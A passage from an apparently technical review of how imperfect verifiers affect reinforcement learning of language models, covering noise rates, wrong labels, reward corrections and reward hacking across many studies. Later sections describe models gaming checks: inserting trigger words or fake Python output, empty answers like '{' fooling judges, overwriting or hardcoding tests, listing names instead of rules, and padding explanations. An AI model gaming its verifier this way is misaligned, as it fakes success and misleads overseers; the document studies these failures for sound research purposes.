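The factor p²(1 − p)² is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1, because a policy that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong produces few contrasting answers for the update to compare. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction in which p moves. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, p has no systematic drift. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and more training makes the policy worse.

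### How much slower?

Suppose the false positive rate is 0.2 and the false negative rate is 0.3, so J = 0.5. At p = 0.5 the verifier accepts 45% of responses and σ is 0.497. The speed is 0.5/0.497 × 0.0625 = 0.063, in units of η. A perfect verifier gives 1/0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.125, so the errors halve the speed. But they don't halve it everywhere:

| Share of wrong responses | Speed relative to a perfect verifier |
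|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 11% |

Integrating the equation shows that reducing the share of wrong responses from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it from 50% to 1% takes about five times as long. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, that J = 0.5 requires about twice the compute, therefore underestimates the compute needed when a policy is already good.

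This happens because GRPO divides by σ. When a policy is nearly always right and the verifier is perfect, the rewards hardly vary, so the division magnifies the rare failures. False negatives keep the rewards varying even among correct responses, which removes the magnification. Late in training, the share of wrong responses then shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

The derivation treats each prompt separately and assumes small steps, fresh rollouts and errors that depend only on whether a response is correct. It describes the average update, but updates computed from real groups of eight or sixteen rollouts vary around that average. With several kinds of correct and incorrect responses, the sign of J still determines the direction of the average update, but progress is slower if the incorrect responses are spread over many kinds.

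The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty, and this omission matters more. With a penalty, p settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference policy, and verifier errors weaken only the pull of the reward. Suppose the reference policy is wrong half the time and the penalty's weight is 0.05 times the learning rate. In Rad and colleagues' extended equation, p then settles at about 3% with a perfect verifier and 11% with the verifier above. Random errors therefore both slow training and lower final accuracy under a KL penalty.

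### Tests with artificial noise

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
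|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. Every noisy run finished below the clean one, but 1,410 steps were too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up, so it is still unclear whether they would reach the same endpoint. The software also gave zero reward to responses that exceeded the length limit, which may have caused part of the collapse at J = −0.1.

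*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more compute can make up for verifier errors, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The gap in accuracy persisted as the number of rollouts per prompt grew, and extra rollouts brought sharply diminishing returns. This counts against the idea that developers can compensate for a poor verifier just by adding compute. The experiment is a weaker test of the equation than longer training would be, because extra rollouts make each update less noisy but don't make the average update larger.

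### Which kind of error costs more?

At J = 0.3, false positives lowered the score of Rad and colleagues' policy by 1.4 points more than false negatives did. In the grade-school experiment, false negatives were more harmful. Both results are consistent with the equation, because two verifiers with the same J can have different values of σ.

In the code experiment, the policy started wrong 87% of the time. With false negatives only, the verifier accepts few responses at that point, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies the successes it accepts. With false positives only, the verifier also accepts most of the wrong responses, and σ is more than twice as large. At that starting point, the equation predicts that learning is 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. The order reverses when the policy is wrong less than half the time (p < 0.5). The grade-school result would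 fit if those policies were right more than half the time for most of training, but this is a guess, and averages over easy and hard problems make the comparison less clear.

Rad and colleagues relate their result to the late-stage rates of 1/t and 1/t². Those rates can't explain it, because under them false negatives do more harm than false positives. Their general advice that false positives are especially dangerous is more reliable for hard problems than for easy ones, at least when the errors are random.

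### Errors that affect a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the structure of the noise as well as its rate. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, using groups of 16 rollouts and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. With a set probability, they reversed one of four things: a single test result, all the results of one rollout, one test's results across the whole group, or every result in the group. They drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up. These are the final validation rewards at a noise rate of 10%:

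| What the noise reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, across the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the order within each pair of similar settings means little. But noise that affected the whole group harmed both models less.

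Some algebra explains why. Reversing every reward in a group turns each r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is

$$(1-\varepsilon)A+\varepsilon(-A)=(1-2\varepsilon)A$$

At 10% noise, nine in ten updates are correct, one in ten is reversed, and the average update is 80% as large as it would be without noise. This factor, 1 − 2ε, equals J and doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so the late slowdown described above doesn't occur.

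Reversing the rewards of individual rollouts corrupts many more groups than reversing whole groups at the same rate. At 10% noise, only 19% of groups of 16 have no errors. The damage is worst on easy problems. If all 16 rollouts are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so there is no update. Reversing just one gives that correct response an advantage of −3.87, and at 10% noise, 81% of these groups have some false difference in rewards.

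For whole-group noise, Plesner and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B with three to six seeds per setting. The table gives the change in reward from the clean average of 0.890, over two fixed evaluations late in training:

| Noise rate | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

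Gupta and Joshi cite this work for the finding that noise of up to 15% lowers performance by less than two points. But the current version notes that the intervals allow larger losses, and it gives no safe threshold. The intervals also cover only differences between seeds on the same 90 validation problems. Part of the measured robustness may come from formatting, because the noise did not affect the penalty for responses without a code block. Even at 50% noise, the policy could still learn to produce a code block.

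Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but that experiment can't show which kind of error is worse. They made one random decision per group about false negatives and another about false positives. When only one error occurs, every rollout in the group gets the same reward and the advantages vanish. When both occur, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates therefore doesn't change the probability of each outcome.

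Tolerance also depends on the model, in ways that J doesn't capture. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

### Wrong labels that match the policy's mistakes

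Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They studied errors in the answer key, using apparently wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as labels. They used GPT-5 Pro and other checks to remove answers that were actually correct, which left 12,769 problems with false labels. They then trained the same model on these problems with GRPO.

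After training with every label wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC, an easier competition. Training on the wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. With more than one attempt per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Its rewards during training were 149% higher than with correct labels, because it already tended to give the wrong answers used as labels.

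This is consistent with the J equation, which applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 42% of the time and gives other wrong answers the remaining 28%. If the answer key contains the popular wrong answer, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. J is then −0.6 on this problem, and training should make the policy worse at it. If a fifth of the problems are like this and the rest are clean, the average J is still well above zero, at 0.68, but a fifth of the updates push the policy the wrong way, on the same problems each time. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments with 20% noise, by contrast, J was 0.6 on every problem, and a verifier that made an error in one round was likely to give a correct verdict in the next.

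Real verifier errors lie between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the errors on eight rollouts for the same prompt, though part of it may reflect the prompt's difficulty. A verifier that always misreads a certain kind of answer repeats the error in every epoch, as a faulty answer key does.

At low noise rates, the two papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. With 10% of the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points, which is within Plesner and colleagues' interval for the same rate, although the tasks differ.

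A wrong label does active harm only if the policy sometimes produces that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label *inactive* if the policy never produces it. Every rollout then fails, and the problem is wasted. An *active* wrong label matches some of the rollouts, so training reinforces those wrong answers. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 problems with each kind of noise. Before training, it averaged 24.8 on six mathematics tests.

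| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active labels were worse at every rate, but the policy ended up below its starting point only at 90%. The two kinds were surprisingly close over much of the range, and the six-point gap at 10% comes from only 80 problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The gap was wider on three tests outside mathematics, with averages of 57.2 and 49.1 at 50% noise.

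Yang and colleagues also explain why wrong labels do less damage than the equation would predict for a prompt in isolation. Early in a run with 50% noise, the policy's most common answer became correct more often, even on mislabelled problems, because what it learned from the clean problems carried over. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind. This transfer may also account for the milder results in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most of seven combinations of model and subject, accuracy stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% of the labels wrong. With 70% wrong, Qwen models kept some gains on mathematics and science, but Llama fitted false labels almost as fast as true ones.

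Completely random labels can be worse than plausible ones. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answers, the model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Such labels are nearly inactive because the policy matches them only by accident, but a single match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87. This may be why the random numbers did much more harm than Yang and colleagues' inactive labels, which were strings the model was unlikely ever to write.

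Zhu and Kang's most practical evidence comes from human mistakes. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions to translate into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). Across five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points compared with training on the originals. The dataset is very noisy, but it was widely used.

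### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the error rates are known, we can undo their effect on the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a *backward correction*. It replaces the verifier's reward r with

$$\tilde r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

For the verifier with error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, an accepted response now earns (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6, and a rejected one earns −0.4. A correct response passes 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average. A wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

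In standard GRPO this correction has no effect by itself, because normalising within the group cancels both the constant and the factor 1/J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) therefore also changes the divisor. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its correction makes the average gradient equal to the one from clean rewards. For GRPO it has to estimate the standard deviation of the clean rewards, so the result is only approximate. If the verifier above accepts one response in eight, the implied share of correct responses is (0.125 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.15, and the method has to replace impossible estimates like this with a small positive value.

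According to Gupta and Joshi, correction raised the score in one of Cai and colleagues' noisy settings from 20.4 to 31.2. They also report that independent errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points before correction, depending on the model, in the experiments behind *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Those runs used a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about six points, so correction may partly make up for a weakness in the training set-up.

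An unbiased average also doesn't restore lost information. If J is constant and there is no division by the standard deviation, the correction just multiplies the step size by 1/J, which enlarges the random part of the update along with the useful part.

Zhu and Kang tested another of Cai and colleagues' methods, the *forward correction*, and gave it the true error rates. With half of the labels wrong, it did no better than plain GRPO. On the database task, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on clean data. A single pair of rates describes the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which problems have a negative J.

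In practice, developers would also have to estimate the verifier's error rates. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this requires correct labels, which developers may not have, and that the false positive rate rises as the policy learns to satisfy partial checks.

Replacing individual labels is more promising when the errors come from the answer key. Yang and colleagues replaced a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer had been gaining support and stayed the same over several rounds. With 50% active noise, the average mathematics score rose from 35.5 to 41.9. At 90%, it reached only 25.1, because the method depends on the policy already getting most of the answers right.

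### Why did random rewards help Qwen models?

Gupta and Joshi recount that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The policy should have learned nothing, because J is zero when the reward is a coin flip. Ordinary Llama models got worse when trained on the same random rewards.

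Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from wrong labels, which are easier to explain. A response without a readable final answer can't match any label, so the policy learns to finish and to present its answer properly even when the labels are wrong. Zhu and Kang also found that some of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Neither explanation applies to coin flips, because they don't depend on the response.

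Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from coin-flip rewards to clipping, which limits the relative change in each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, one update can raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.012. They argued that this favours responses the model already considers likely. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by switching clipping off. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they estimated that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Clipping made the policy's output less varied, but accuracy could rise whether variety fell or grew.

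Another explanation is contamination. Qwen's mathematics models appear to have seen many MATH-500 problems before, so any disturbance that makes them more confident might bring out memorised answers. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the gains. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions also gained from random rewards, rising from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before its unclipped training broke down. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, showed no similar gain. That is good evidence that contamination isn't sufficient, but it could still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base and its teacher were both contaminated on MATH-500.

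They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If c of the G rollouts in a group are correct, a perfect verifier gives the correct ones a total reward of c(G − c)/G above the group's mean. Coin-flip rewards remove all of that on average, which is a loss of 4 when eight of 16 rollouts are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. The smaller loss fits their observation that accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models. But random rewards leave no useful signal on average for strong or weak models, so the argument explains why a strong model might not get worse, not why it improves.

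One possible explanation for gains from random rewards is that a policy which becomes more consistent usually settles on its most common answer, which is right more often in a strong model. In line with this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with random rewards on a fairly easy training set, but on past AIME problems its performance drifted with no clear trend. However, Chen and colleagues warn that greater consistency doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gains from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and evaluations. In Rad and colleagues' code experiment with a general-purpose Qwen model, training at J = 0 added only 0.6 points.

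## Which verifier errors does training learn to exploit?

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of incorrect ones. If its errors are random, every kind of wrong response earns an average reward of 0.05, so the policy earns most by answering correctly. But the same 5% could come from a single kind of wrong response that makes up 5% of the policy's errors and is always accepted. That response earns 1, more than the 0.9 a correct response earns on average. Youden's index J, the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for incorrect ones, starts at 0.85 in both cases. It stays there if the errors are random, but with the persistent error it drops as training makes that response more common, to 0.5 when it accounts for 40% of wrong responses and to −0.1 when it accounts for all of them.

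A persistent false positive can do harm even if the verifier accepts every correct response, because the two then earn the same reward. Training tends to favour whichever is more common at the start. In a simplified policy with one parameter for each kind of response, the average update to the parameter for kind k is proportional to

$$\pi_k\,(r_k-\bar r)$$

where π_k is the probability of that kind, r_k is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose 5% of responses are correct, 10% are wrong but always pass, and the rest fail. The average reward is 0.15, so the updates are 0.0425 for the correct responses and 0.085 for the wrong ones that pass, and the lead of the wrong ones grows. Once nearly every response passes, the updates shrink to nothing, whether or not the policy has learned to solve the problem.

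A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the prompt or response. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can produce responses that trigger it often enough for training to reinforce them.

### Errors injected into simple sums

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 new problems per step. In each run they spoiled the exact verifier in one way:

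- Random errors reversed the verdict on 20% or 50% of the correct answers, or of the incorrect ones.
- Systematic false negatives rejected correct answers that used a common LaTeX format, or all correct answers in English.
- Systematic false positives accepted any answer close enough to the right one, or any response that contained a chosen word.

The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems with a single attempt each, estimated from 16 samples per problem.

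| Verifier error | Qwen, 1.7B | OLMo, 7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in the LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
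| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, the true reward rises more slowly but ends near its usual level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then levels off too low, and in a *collapse*, it falls. The term "delay" fits OLMo's 80.0% only loosely, because it was still 13.5 points short when training ended.

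The false negatives did little lasting damage because the policies learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected everything in English, almost no correct answer passed at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't avoid the error and can't learn that subject from the verifier.

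Learning plateaued because the verifier that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly all rollouts earned the same reward. In the "Certainly" case, the policy put the word in front of a solution that was usually sound. The Qwen model still solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with the exact verifier.

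With "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.0534. After training, the Qwen model solved only 4.0% of problems within 16 attempts, down from 86.2%, so the collapse had also removed most of its policy coverage.

The same outcomes appeared with three random seeds, with two variants of GRPO and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. All of these runs used one arithmetic task and errors that the experimenters designed.

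### Why did two words have such different effects?

The verifier treated "Certainly" and "python" identically, but the policy used them in different kinds of response. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

$$C(t)=\operatorname{mean}\{A^*(y):y\in S_t\}$$

S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each would get from an exact verifier. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, each of the two correct solutions had an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one had −0.58. A phrase that appears in one correct and one incorrect solution therefore has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a phrase that appears only in incorrect solutions has −0.58.

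To test the idea, they chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training, and trained one model for each, with the verifier accepting any response that contained the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
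| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat endlessly instead of answering. Responses containing "Let me verify" were about as unlikely to be correct, but that phrase was less than half as common, and it disappeared as the policy learned to solve the sums. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the correct solutions that contained them, and training then plateaued.

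The initial false positive rate doesn't determine the outcome. "To the result" and "reason step by" started at almost the same frequency, but one run ended at 0.68 and the other at 0.02. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but trained worse policies, probably because it rewarded a consistent overestimate or underestimate.

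Whether a model learns an exploit also depends on how reliably the exploit works. When the verifier accepted wrong answers with "python" only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and at 50% neither learned the exploit. This fits the comparison of average rewards. A wrong response that passes half the time earns 0.5 on average, which is more than the policy earns from its usual answers when it solves a fifth of the problems, but less once it solves most of them. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" during training did as well as with an exact verifier, because there was no exploit to reinforce.

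These results are more useful for explaining what happened than for helping a developer predict it, because calculating the conditional advantage requires the true reward for at least a sample of responses. Even the "rare" phrases appeared in one response in twenty, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits that a policy finds once in 10,000 attempts.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

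Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simpler prediction on the natural errors of language models used as judges. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each kind they calculated its *exposure*, the number of rewarded responses to expect per training step:

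$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\text{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per step (256 here), p̂ is the share of the starting policy's responses that are of this kind, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts such a response. If 4% of the policy's responses are "{" and the judge accepts "{" on 60% of problems, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 ≈ 6.1.

Lyu and colleagues found only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses from the unmodified policy, and three control runs of 300 steps showed no exploitation. They therefore first fine-tuned the policy briefly on data that included the empty answers, with each kind making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting the kind that the judge accepted most often would have been right in 6 runs, and predicting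 the kind that the policy wrote most often would have been right in 2.

All 12 runs used hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight tries. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to these problems early in training, so an accepted "{" got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of responses to easier problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Hard problems also leave fewer correct responses to compete with the exploit.

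Exposure also helps explain why a policy in Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the general model it came from, although meaningless symbols fooled the two at similar rates. But Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned verifier accepts the string "{" on 63% of problems, while the general model accepts it on 13%. In their own runs on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier with all three seeds and the general model with one of the three.

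Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, it later gave way to another kind of empty answer, which the judge accepted more often. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. In programming tasks, *SimHack* (2026) found that hacking did not always take over sooner when its initial rate was higher, and that the timing varied between training recipes and even between repeated runs of the same recipe.

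A policy can also learn an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could pass by overwriting the test. Gupta and Joshi report that after the models imitated solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking, two of six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The hacking carried over to HumanEval's Python problems, where the models wrote the answers to visible tests into their programs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate there rose from 0.03 before both stages of training to 0.38 after them.

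### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Most of the exploits so far are junk that a person would spot at once. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) describe one that looks more like an answer. Each task gives the model descriptions of some trains and their cars, along with each train's direction, east or west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. A model can therefore pass by writing "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on, without finding any pattern.

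Helff and colleagues detect shortcuts by renaming the objects. Train 0 might become t1, for example, but its car stays red. A rule about red cars still gives the right directions after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. The researchers count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. More than nine in ten shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the tasks. Some shortcuts were lists of individual cars' names disguised as rules.

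Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to RLVR because none of the eight models they classify as trained without it took any shortcuts. That comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models, so their classification of those models is a presumption. OLMo 3 also took no shortcuts at either 7 or 32 billion parameters, despite having had RLVR training, although OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

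Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and one with the renamed check. With the original check as the reward, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept climbing while the score on the renamed one levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each version only once, so we don't know how much the timing varies. The renamed check also catches only answers that depend on names, so a rule that fits the visible trains through some accidental property would pass both checks.

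### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact reward

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, wanted to predict the damage from the verifier before training any policy. They needed a task where a program could score both reasons and answers exactly, so they chose access rules for AI agents. A *gate* allows or blocks a request to use a tool, depending on ten features such as the user's role, the target domain and whether the message contains personal data. The policy receives the rules, the request and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision.

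There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can try them all and find the smallest sets of features that settle a decision. For example, if a rule blocks personal data from going to a public domain, those two features are enough, because the request stays blocked whatever the other eight are. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any of the smallest sets, and recall is the share of one complete set that the explanation cites.

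They then built seven flawed verifiers and audited them with sample explanations whose cited features they controlled. For each verifier, they recorded the *selection error*, which is the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

| Verifier | What it rewards | Selection error | Average error in score | True reward after training |
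|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Recall, ignoring precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Stating the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noisy | The true reward, after misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
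| Outdated | The true reward under rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse | The true reward, with related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | The true reward, with a model identifying the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 0.731 after initial fine-tuning. It trained for 150 steps against each verifier. Where the table gives two results, they come from two seeds. All results are for 96 requests to gates that were not used in training.

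The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led to *padding*, one of four patterns that emerged. Adding features to an explanation can't make it less sufficient, so the policy cited more and more of them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its true reward 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gave it 1.00. In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the verifier's average score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

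The outcome-only verifier led to *starvation*. The prompt contains the decision, so nearly every explanation stated it correctly and got the same reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The noisy verifier led to *dilution*. It misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations, which weakened the signal without favouring any particular trick. The outdated and coarse verifiers and the language-model judge did little or no harm. Their scores were often wrong, but they usually ranked explanations correctly, and the training algorithm depends mainly on the ranking.

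Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that, for a given selection error, a verifier whose scores are too high does 2.3 times as much damage as one whose scores are too low. That figure weights selection error by the share of steps that produced an update. Without the weighting, the damage is more even. The sufficiency verifier and the noisy verifier had similar selection errors, and training with them lowered the policy's performance by 0.22 and 0.21 respectively, compared with training on the exact reward. A more practical difference is that the sufficiency verifier's high scores hid the damage, whereas the noisy verifier's scores understated the policy's performance.

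The team measured the selection errors in the table in a second audit, on the training gates, after these runs. The formula linking selection error to damage was therefore fitted to known results, and replication is the real test of it. An audit before training, on one fixed gate, gave similar figures of 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier.

The result held up only in part when the team rewrote the training software and tried eight more configurations, some with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, far below the original 0.22. Changing the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the length of training didn't explain the gap. With one seed, the outcome-only verifier lowered the true reward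 as much as the sufficiency verifier did, so starvation isn't always the milder problem. On 14 real access policies, the task was too easy for much training to occur, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. A planned run with an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the team's hardware.

Together, the runs support using selection error as a warning sign before training, but not to forecast how much a policy will lose.

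### Leaky tests that did little harm

The clearest counter-example comes from ordinary unit tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) fixed the main analysis in advance, then trained two groups of models on the same 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One group was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using the roughly 105 extra tests per task in MBPP+. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds and 400 steps for each set of tests.

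The original tests accept the same wrong program every time it appears, so these errors are persistent. The errors inflated the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points. Yet on 292 held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points better (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points.

About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests, but this share was already that high in the first steps and did not grow. In 12% of the groups with any program that passed the original tests, all of the passing programs failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to wrong programs. Zhang also sampled programs from models before any training and found that, in 7 to 10 of 11 cases depending on the method of averaging, the typical wrong outputs were already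 at least as common among the wrongly accepted programs as they were after training. The original tests were rewarding mistakes the models already made, and training didn't make those mistakes noticeably more frequent.

Doubling the training to 800 steps made no detectable difference in two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, with three seeds each. The evidence is good for DeepSeek-Coder but weaker for Llama, where the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time.

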